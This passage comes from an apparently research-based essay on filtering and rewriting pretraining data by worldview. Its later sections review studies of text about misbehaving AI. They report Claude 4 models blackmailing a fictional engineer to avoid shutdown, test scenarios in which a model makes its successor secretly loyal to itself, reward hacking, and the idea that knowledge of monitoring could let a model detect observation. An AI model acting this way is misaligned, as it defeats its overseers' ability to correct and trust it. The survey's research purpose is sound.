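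A builder can avoid some of this loss by keeping the originals and recording each change. Grokipedia records its changes poorly. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, after which the site's log listed many edits it had previously accepted as rejected. On the actress Prunella Scales's page, nine of ten accepted edits were wrongly listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include their changes.

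### When rewriting improves a corpus

Musk is right that ordinary web text contains many errors. Rewriting such text is common, and Gold and colleagues did it for their German model. It can also save good material, since an editor can fix one wrong date in a long, useful page instead of deleting the whole page.

Whether correction helps depends on how many errors there were to begin with. Imagine a model that fixes 80% of false statements and wrongly changes 1% of true ones. For every million statements, the results would be:

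| False before | Fixed | Newly made false | False after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 40,000 | 9,500 | 19,500 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 8,000 | 9,900 | 11,900 |

The same model would remove most of the errors from a carelessly written collection but make a carefully written one slightly worse. On these assumptions, a builder would do better to rewrite forum posts and leave good encyclopedias alone, whereas Musk began with Wikipedia.

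These totals also treat every error as equally harmful. Mistakes by thousands of unconnected writers vary, so a model trained on all their text can often learn the right answer from the majority. A single rewriting model tends to repeat the same mistake wherever the subject comes up, and 9,900 errors that all favour one side of a dispute could do more damage than 50,000 scattered ones.

That risk is greatest on political subjects, where people disagree about what counts as an error and where Grok seems to depart furthest from Wikipedia. Gold and colleagues tried to change the style of a page and keep its content, whereas Musk wants to change the content and has said which way he thinks the existing text leans. To show that Grok was correcting errors and not just opinions, xAI could publish a random sample of its changes beside the original passages and have fact-checkers with different politics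 grade both versions without knowing which was Grok's.

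## Experiments that remove a subject and measure what the model loses

None of the builders described so far is known to have trained a matched model, one that differs only in its training text, so nobody can say what their models lost through their choice of text. Researchers have trained matched models, but very few of their experiments filter by worldview. The best causal evidence comes from filters with other purposes, such as preventing a model from learning dangerous biology. These filters work like worldview-driven ones, but a branch of biology is easier to define than a political outlook.

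### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer could publish a model's weights without strangers retraining it for harm. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of mostly English web text. They trained one model on the whole corpus and the others on versions without documents on biology relevant to weapons. They repeated a little of the remaining text in the filtered versions so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

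The filter had two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. To build the blocklist, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant to the subject, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to the classifier, which judged the text as a whole. The blocklist cleared more than 91% of documents, so the more compute-intensive classifier ran on fewer than 9%. Building and running the entire filter added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

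For the first and longest stage of training their main models, the researchers filtered the data with the blocklist alone, without the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. Most of these were probably harmless, because only 44% of the documents the blocklist flagged in a test set were targets, though it caught 98% of the targets. A filter that used the classifier with a high threshold removed only 0.94% of the same corpus.

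The table shows the results in percent. Each question in the two tests of the removed subject has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt lists all four. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The general average covers four tests of exam knowledge, common sense and reading.

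| Filter, main stage | Filter, late stage | Removed subject, multiple choice | Removed subject, options hidden | Exam knowledge | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |
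| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 56.22 |

With the options hidden, all the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they scored around ten points above chance, which is too much to be luck across 868 questions. Clues in the options may explain this, even though the researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model was also weak. It scored only 36% with the options hidden, against 46% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a stronger model.

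The general scores barely changed. The apparent gain of almost two points in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. Scores on that test are unstable, since elsewhere the paper reports 52% for the unfiltered model. The loss of 1.7 points in exam knowledge under the strictest filter might be real, since some exam questions are about biology, but it is small given that the filter discards one document in twelve.

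Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. A religious model that had never seen a heresy in training could presumably explain it from a pasted encyclopedia article, and retrieval would undo much of the exclusion if the model could search documents that contained the excluded material.

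The team also tried replacing the removed papers with false versions, which is closer to the rewriting that Musk proposed. They had a language model rewrite the papers with wrong details and added the results to the late stage of training. This didn't help, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the removed subject. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to guess better, and that the errors were too inconsistent to instill a false belief. Rewriting the papers to tell one consistent story might work better, and an earlier experiment at Anthropic had succeeded in implanting false beliefs.

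### Removing medicine word by word

Filtering whole documents removes harmless sentences along with the targeted ones, and it misses targeted sentences in documents about other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology intact. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

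To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier to predict the labels and ran it over the entire corpus. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

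The researchers then trained models in two ways. In masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Token filtering suits medicine because about 77% of the documents contained at least some medical tokens. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford built for comparison flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering with it would have discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical tokens in most of the corpus.

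The effect was measured as the amount of compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally badly. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Under the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training text, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model roughly as well as one with around 330 million.

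On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities stayed about the same, though token filtering slightly reduced the biology score. When the researchers varied the share of all tokens removed from 3% to 50%, stricter filtering also worsened prediction of non-medical text.

A user would see the loss in the models' written answers. Asked how adults get botulism, the masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models gave temperatures below which each occurs, as if the question were about the weather. The model with document filtering described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare failure of the pancreas. These models were small and would have made mistakes anyway, but the unfiltered model got all three answers roughly right.

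A builder might prefer a model that recognises the forbidden subject and declines to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The token-filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. If that carries over, a model trained without heterodox theology might recognise that a question is unfamiliar but be unable to tell Arianism from Pelagianism, a distinction a teacher of doctrine would want it to make.

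The filter was about ten times less effective when the researchers began filtering only after 40% of training. This is a problem for builders who start from someone else's base model, as Adams did with Neo.

Filtering also worked better on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its explanation is that a small model predicts any subject mostly from general patterns of language, which it can learn from the remaining text, while a larger model relies more on details specific to the subject, which the filter removes. The trend may not continue indefinitely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a very capable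 model could learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

How quickly a filtered model regains the removed knowledge depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on another 305 million tokens about the removed subject, and the models still showed less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. But *DETER* (2026), a paper on making medical knowledge harder to restore, reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart. The two results are compatible if models relearn a field's vocabulary and phrasing faster than its facts, but nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

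### Toxic text and low-quality text

Earlier experiments removed text for its tone or quality, and their results were less clear. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They then gave every model the same further training on each test task, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. To filter for toxicity, they used a commercial classifier that scores text for insults, threats and profanity, and tried cut-offs from lenient to severe.

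Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it and at answering questions on most subjects. Quality filtering had the opposite effects. The models answered questions better, despite having less text to learn from, but produced more toxic output. Toxic text is not always low in quality. The books in the Pile, for example, scored as both high in quality and unusually toxic. Longpre and colleagues could not predict a filter's effects from the measurable traits of the text it removed, so a builder has to train a model to find out what a filter does.

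The benefit of quality filtering may also disappear as models get larger and train for longer. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, making many passes over the text. The smallest models did best on filtered text. From 330 million parameters up, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually predicted clean, educational and encyclopedic-style text better than models trained on any of the filtered versions. Even documents with their words shuffled improved the larger models, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear close together.

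Filters are still useful today despite this result. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used for one model. But the result does suggest that a model learns something from nearly all text, and that a builder who admits only approved sources loses more than the excluded sources' reputation would imply. Longpre and colleagues came to a similar view. The most useful parts of their corpora were books and varied web pages, and the best models used every source, including those with little connection to the test questions.

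In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text is useful in training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a constant 20 billion tokens from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but also better at detecting toxicity and easier to correct afterwards. To correct the models, the researchers used a form of steering. They found the parts of the network that best separate toxic text from other text, and pushed the activity of those parts away from toxicity while the model wrote. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

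Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. Suppressing a rare concept therefore disturbs the others in that space. With more examples, the concept becomes more distinct, and suppressing it does less damage. The measured change was modest, though. Simple classifiers reading the network's activity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text. The total amount of text also grew by more than a quarter, so the small gain in general ability reported at moderate amounts of 4chan text could come partly from the extra text.

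O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology but backfires for toxicity because the first involves knowledge and the second a propensity. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never saw them can't produce it. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as rudely, and doesn't depend on having read any particular fact or insult. To test this idea, they compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one of them without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and a prompt full of bad examples swayed it more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

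The distinction is a hypothesis based on small models. If it holds, it matters a great deal for worldview-driven filters, because O'Brien and colleagues count alignment with a set of principles as a propensity. Leaving out a banned pamphlet could stop a model from learning its contents, but would be much less likely to stop the model from favoring its position when a user asks about the same grievance. Filters on text about misbehaving AI would face the same difficulty, since they also target a propensity.

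### Adding partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a worldview experiment, and it added slanted text to existing models. The researchers continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Each held left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The researchers first removed posts that looked hateful, so that any effect would come from the politics of ordinary text. They measured each model's lean with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10.

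Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, the largest shift the paper highlights. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

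This experiment changed the training text and observed the result, as the later state-media experiment on Llama 2 also did, whereas Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation between a corpus's politics and a model's. But this experiment's measurement is cruder. Critics of the political compass test say its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear. RoBERTa also can't hold a conversation, so its "opinions" are the probabilities it gives to words like "agree" and "oppose" when filling in a blank.

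Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent, adjusted for unequal class sizes, followed by their scores on hate speech against three groups.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech | Misinformation | Against Black people | Against Christians | Against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 88.80 | – | – | – |
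| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 88.61 | 89.93 | 87.82 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 | 89.84 | 87.65 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 86.51 | 88.81 | 89.62 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 | 88.03 | 87.65 | 83.69 |

Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed, but the models made different errors. Left-leaning models were better at spotting hate speech against Black people, and the model trained on right-leaning news was better at spotting it against Christians. The results only partly support the paper's broader claim that right-leaning models do better for dominant groups such as men, because the right-leaning news model had the highest score for men but the right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest. On misinformation, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, and right-leaning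 models did the reverse. As with the Chinese encyclopedias, a builder who checked only the average score could easily miss the effects of a worldview-driven filter.

Combining the predictions of the partisan models raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.88%, about two percentage points above the original RoBERTa. Groups of models usually outperform their individual members, so this isn't strong evidence that political variety caused the improvement.

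### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers have gone much further and removed everything written after a certain year. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), the text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM's training data stops at 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, lists several others trained from scratch, including Ranke-4B.

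*Chronologic* (2026) tested whether such a model is an expert on its own period by asking Talkie and modern models to answer questions about the past and to write in the style of a given time. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Knowledge of the period | Writing in period style | Fidelity to the date | Authenticity to human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 20.3 | 12.6 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
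| Talkie, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.5 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 50.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 60.9 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 24.0 |

The strongest modern models showed about four times as much knowledge of the past as Talkie did, despite being trained mostly on recent text, but Talkie's prose was more convincing. Talkie's base model also came first in every category when *Chronologic* scored models on the probabilities they assigned to authentic answers, although scores on the longer answers partly reflect a model's grasp of style.

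None of these modern models matches Talkie in everything but the cut-off, which probably explains only part of the knowledge gap. Qwen2.5 7B has no such cut-off and scored about the same as Talkie. It differs from Gemini in size, amount of training text and later training to reason. Measuring the effect of the missing century fairly would require a second 13-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way on the same amount of modern text.

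Prediction scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports how many bits per byte each model needed for text from before and after its own cut-off (lower is better):

| Model | Cut-off | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
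| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Talkie, which lacked most of a century of text, was 41% worse on later text. Llama was 42% worse on text from after 2023, though it lacked only a few years. Part of the gap must therefore come from something other than the missing years, perhaps a difference in the kinds of text used for the two periods. TimeCapsuleLLM's low ratio doesn't show that it predicted later text well, since it predicted everything badly.

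Later facts can get into these models despite the date rule. Almost all text from before 1930 survives on paper, so software has to turn scanned pages into text. The newest software for this uses AI models that can insert modern facts when filling in a smudged line. Talkie's makers avoided it and used older character recognition, which makes more spelling errors but cannot add modern facts. Later facts could also come from a modern preface bound into an old novel, or from chat training if a current model wrote the example conversations.

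Other shortcuts fail completely. *Lüshi-1840* notes that MonadGPT, which imitates old texts, has no real cut-off because its maker fine-tuned a modern model. The makers of one Chinese model removed Latin letters and Arabic numerals from their corpus but never checked when the texts were written. The usual test for leaks measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of dated events and compares it with a modern model's. If a model with a 1930 cut-off assigns at least as high a probability to a description of a 1936 election as to one of a 1926 election, later text has probably got into its training data.

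Date is about the simplest criterion for filtering training data, because every document has a date, even if nobody recorded it. Developers who want to exclude a worldview have no comparable label to filter by.

### What a worldview-driven filter could remove cleanly

Material is easiest to remove cleanly when it is already sorted. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how developers of AI models for genomes and proteins leave out certain viruses, and biological databases generally record which organism each sequence belongs to. Weapons-related biology is harder to separate because it is mixed into ordinary prose, but it has thousands of technical terms that rarely occur elsewhere, so removing it took few resources.

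Some politically forbidden subjects, such as a single massacre, a banned religious movement or a dissident's biography, involve a limited set of names, places and dates. A government could probably remove most of these facts as easily as O'Brien and colleagues removed theirs, and general benchmarks would not reveal the loss. A model might still use the remaining text to infer some of the missing facts, and anyone could supply the rest in a prompt.

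Evolution would be far harder to remove. Biologists use it to explain antibiotic resistance, crop breeding, fossils and the yearly change in flu vaccines. Removing only pages about Darwin would leave the idea in place, while removing every explanation that relies on it would also take out much of biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford labeled every token to separate medicine from biology, and the model still got slightly worse at biology. They had also chosen a definition of medicine that suited the task, leaving out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A creationist builder couldn't choose such a convenient definition, because the belief at issue is about the explanation that connects the subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unsolved the similar problem of removing a model's skill at attacking computer systems without removing its skill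 at defending them.

Moral and political outlooks are probably even harder to remove. No list of terms can identify the belief that individuals should choose their own way of life, which is found throughout novels, divorce law, advertising and career advice. Removing every document that assumes it would leave a very small corpus and therefore a less capable model. Removing only the documents that argue for it would take out the best statements of the view but leave the documents that assume it. For a builder like Longbeard, the second outcome might be worse, because the model would still give secular advice but be less able to explain the reasons behind it.

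## Removing text about misbehaving AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a narrower filter, which would remove text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They worry that a model could learn to misbehave partly from text that describes AIs misbehaving. Such text includes a lot of science fiction, but also the research and arguments that warn about AI.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

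A base model learns what AIs do from its training corpus, which includes stories about HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and papers on how an AI might hide its goals. If the model receives a text that begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes engineers preparing to shut the assistant down, it uses what it learned to predict what the assistant would do. Post-training starts from what the model has learned and may not replace all of it. The model could then be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, partly because people had predicted that it would.

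Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, named this problem in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He wanted researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models, and have a large lab apply the best ones. The remedies included filtering out the pessimistic text and adding optimistic text. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

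### The Alignment Pretraining experiments

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a late stage of 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers wrote a blocklist with two rules to identify that text. The first removed any document containing certain terms, including fictional villains such as Skynet, AI safety organisations, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and technical words such as "LLM". The second removed documents that mentioned an AI, a robot or a similar entity and also contained a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "evil". Together the rules flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.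 They considered it much more important to catch all the text about misbehaving AI than to keep harmless text, and the removed documents included a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking.

Two other models were trained on the whole corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text and included news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's documents described AIs that chose to misbehave, while the other's described AIs that faced similar choices, behaved well, and had reasons for not misbehaving.

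The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 "article" questions, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503 "textbook" questions.

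The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. Lower is better, and guessing would score 50. The last two columns are for article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, no prompt | Post-trained, with prompt |
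|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, negative text added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered, positive text added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Filtered, positive text added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 7.3 |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices on article questions by 14 points in the base models, but by only 4 to 10 points after post-training, depending on the system prompt. Part of the 14-point gap may be an artefact. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, and averaging over both answer orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, whichever answers it would otherwise favour. The researchers also trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

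Adding positive text had a much larger effect, and filtering contributed little once that text was included. For the base models, filtering the data as well lowered the article score from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the filtered version was slightly worse without a system prompt and slightly better with one. Tice and colleagues concluded that such a small benefit doesn't justify the work of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

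Training on the negative text made the base model slightly worse on article questions, as the hypothesis predicts, but after post-training that model behaved better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour made it easier to train away, as in the earlier experiment with 4chan text. Timing seems to matter, though. When they added negative text only near the end of base training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

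A comparison in the paper's appendix also suggests that text about AI isn't the main influence on the finished model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had neither the filter nor the added documents, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without a system prompt, close to the 13.2% for the model with added positive text. Olmo 3 had far more training of other kinds, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that a developer can get a similar score without either one.

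Neither method protected against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained all four main versions on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and all four began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Later tests and criticism

The obvious objection to these results is that the added documents resembled the test. They described the same scenarios as the article questions, and even the textbook questions had the same format as the article questions and dealt with similar dilemmas.

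OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, supports this objection. OpenAI trained one version of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of the negative documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, without safety training. On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the positive and negative documents had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model.

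Even when documents instil a motive, a small amount of later training can override it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

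The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, had already drawn a similar conclusion from earlier research. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect can happen, but argues that it usually requires very prominent text and little later training to counter it. It also calls the organisation's own writing "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories. The organisation has a stake in this question because a filter would remove text like its scenario *AI 2027*, which Tice and colleagues used as a source for their test questions.

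Other work gives more support for changing pretraining, though again by adding text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, judging the text by a written list of values. Models trained with these comments throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI. Models given the comments only near the end did not, and neither did a model trained without the harmful documents. That model's filter removed harmful text in general, so the result doesn't replicate the experiment on AI-related text. The finding about timing also conflicts with Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from documents added at the end. The studies used different texts and tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains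 the conflict.

None of these later studies removed AI-related text, so the evidence that removing it helps still comes mainly from comparing one filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart.

### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic has chosen to add text. In an earlier test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training. It argues that when that training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction.

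Anthropic researchers wrote documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have, and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through further training with rewards. In another method, training on a small collection of conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on a related set of tests from 22% to about 1%. By May 2026 Anthropic had used its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

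The evidence that science fiction caused the behaviour is still indirect. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was drawing on ideas about AIs in general. But Anthropic did not report training a model without the stories it blames, and good stories might help no matter what caused the problem. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That puts more of the responsibility on other people's writing than the technical account, which begins with a gap in Anthropic's own training.

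### Why this is a worldview question

A filter is worldview-driven if reversing a page's conclusion can change whether the filter removes it. The first of Tice and colleagues' two rules doesn't meet this test, because it removes any page that mentions OpenAI, whatever the page concludes. The second rule, which accounted for most of the flagged documents, could meet it, because it would remove an essay arguing that robots will be dangerous and probably keep one arguing that they will be gentle.

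Tice and colleagues built the filter to answer a scientific question, and they consider it unsuitable for a production model. A company that wanted only the safety benefit would probably remove the pessimistic text about AI and keep the rest, which would cut one side of an ongoing debate about its own product. A legislator who asked the resulting model whether AI needs stricter regulation would get an answer that reflected the industry's optimism and very little of the case against that optimism. The company would have a commercial interest in that answer even if it had filtered the data for safety.

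In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss how AI could go wrong. Turner added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". This protects writers, but as more people learn about public questions from chatbots, arguments that stay online but are filtered out of training data will reach fewer readers.

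Filtering could also make a model less useful for safety work. Another commenter, Raemon, wanted to use moderately advanced AI to help align much more powerful systems, but doubted it could help without knowing how alignment fails. Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model knew little about why an AI might act deceptively.

The case for removal is stronger for some technical details. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model tell when they are watching. Filtering is more likely to work here because the target is knowledge rather than a propensity. Developers could also remove the instructions for a monitoring system and keep the arguments over whether AI is dangerous.

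### Whether adding text avoids the problem

Adding positive text seems to avoid the worst of these problems. The warnings stay in the corpus, the model can explain them, and in the one direct comparison, addition worked much better than removal. It also involved less text. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, while the positive documents totaled only 5 billion. However, adding positive text throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%, while filtering alone lowered it to 48%. Adding the text only near the end limited the drop to about two points.

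But adding documents can also change what a model believes. Many of the positive documents were mock news reports and research papers about events that never happened. A model trained on millions of them might behave better but also underestimate how often real AIs misbehave. Tice and colleagues measured how their models chose to act, but didn't report whether the models' factual beliefs about AI had changed.

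Other experiments suggest that such changes are likely. Anthropic found that documents taught Claude the contents of its constitution better than conversations did, presumably because it had become used to learning facts from documents during pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on first. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using the same approach to teach compassion for animals. A church or a government could use it to teach its own values, and Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media worked in much the same way.

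The influence has limits. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success) as compatible with good behaviour didn't stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly. As with the shipping model, teaching a model to hold or repeat a belief doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. The model could sound more reassuring without being any safer, which may be the worst combination for a user who wants accurate information about AI.

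Some kinds of added text probably distort more than others. A story that is plainly fiction makes no claim about real events. If a document describes Claude as valuing honesty, the training is supposed to make that true. Minder and colleagues kept the original documents and added comments, so the model could still learn what a critic of AI had written, although it also learned the developer's judgement of it. A fabricated news report is harder to defend, because it is false and training will not make it true.

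Developers could measure the distortion by comparing matched models trained with and without the added text. They could ask both models how often AIs have misbehaved in published tests, or what share of experts expect serious harm, and check the answers against the record. If the model trained with the added text were consistently too optimistic, the developer would have improved its behaviour but made its answers about the AI industry less accurate.

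## What a filtered model infers from the remaining text, and how well calibrated it is

If a builder filters a conclusion out of the training data but leaves in the evidence for it, the model may infer the conclusion anyway. Removing the evidence as well also removes facts the model needs to answer questions that nobody objects to.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

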